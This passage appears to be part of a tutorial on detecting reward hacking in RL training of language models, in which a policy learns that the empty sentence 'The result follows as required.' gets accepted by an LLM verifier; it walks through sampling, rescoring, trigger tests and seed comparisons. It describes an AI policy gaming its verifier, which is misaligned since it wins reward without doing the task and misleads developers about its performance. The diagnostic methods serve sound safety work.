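The first step is to read the responses with the highest reward. The developer draws 40 accepted responses from step 380 and finds that 24 consist of the sentence "The result follows as required." These contain no answer in any notation, which rules out the innocent explanation. With 0/1 rewards, all accepted responses have the same reward, so the developer has to draw from them at random, which works only once the exploit is common. At step 300, fewer than 2% of accepted responses are exploits, and a draw of 40 would probably contain one or none.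 Sorting by advantage helps because an accepted response has the highest advantage on a question where the other attempts failed.

Reading can miss errors, because a wrong derivation or a wrong answer with tidy headings can look convincing. The second check is therefore to rescore accepted responses with a different kind of checker, since another language model may share the verifier's weakness. In the example, the rule-based checker confirms 71 of 200 accepted responses. A person reads the other 129 and finds that 8 have correct answers in unusual forms and 121 have no answer, so the checker's mistakes account for only a small part of the gap. For a few questions, the person should also solve the problem without looking at the reference, in case the reference is wrong.

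The next step is to submit the suspected trigger alone to the verifier, using the exact prompt from training. The verifier accepts the sentence on 425 of 500 training questions and accepts a control, "I do not know.", on 5, so it is responding to this particular sentence rather than accepting every short response. If it had accepted the trigger only a few times, the fault would more likely be elsewhere, such as in the code that extracts the answer. A formatting habit can't be submitted alone, so the developer has to add it to ordinary wrong answers and compare the verdicts, much as Su did with headings and bullets.

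Comparing seeds comes last because it requires whole training runs. Suppose the developer repeats the run with three new seeds, and the gap opens at step 290 in one, at step 460 in another, and has not opened by step 600 in the third. A length bias in the loss function would probably have shortened responses in all four runs. An exploit depends partly on when the policy happens to write the trigger, so a run without the gap does not show that the verifier is sound.

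Testing a repaired verifier takes several seeds for the same reason.
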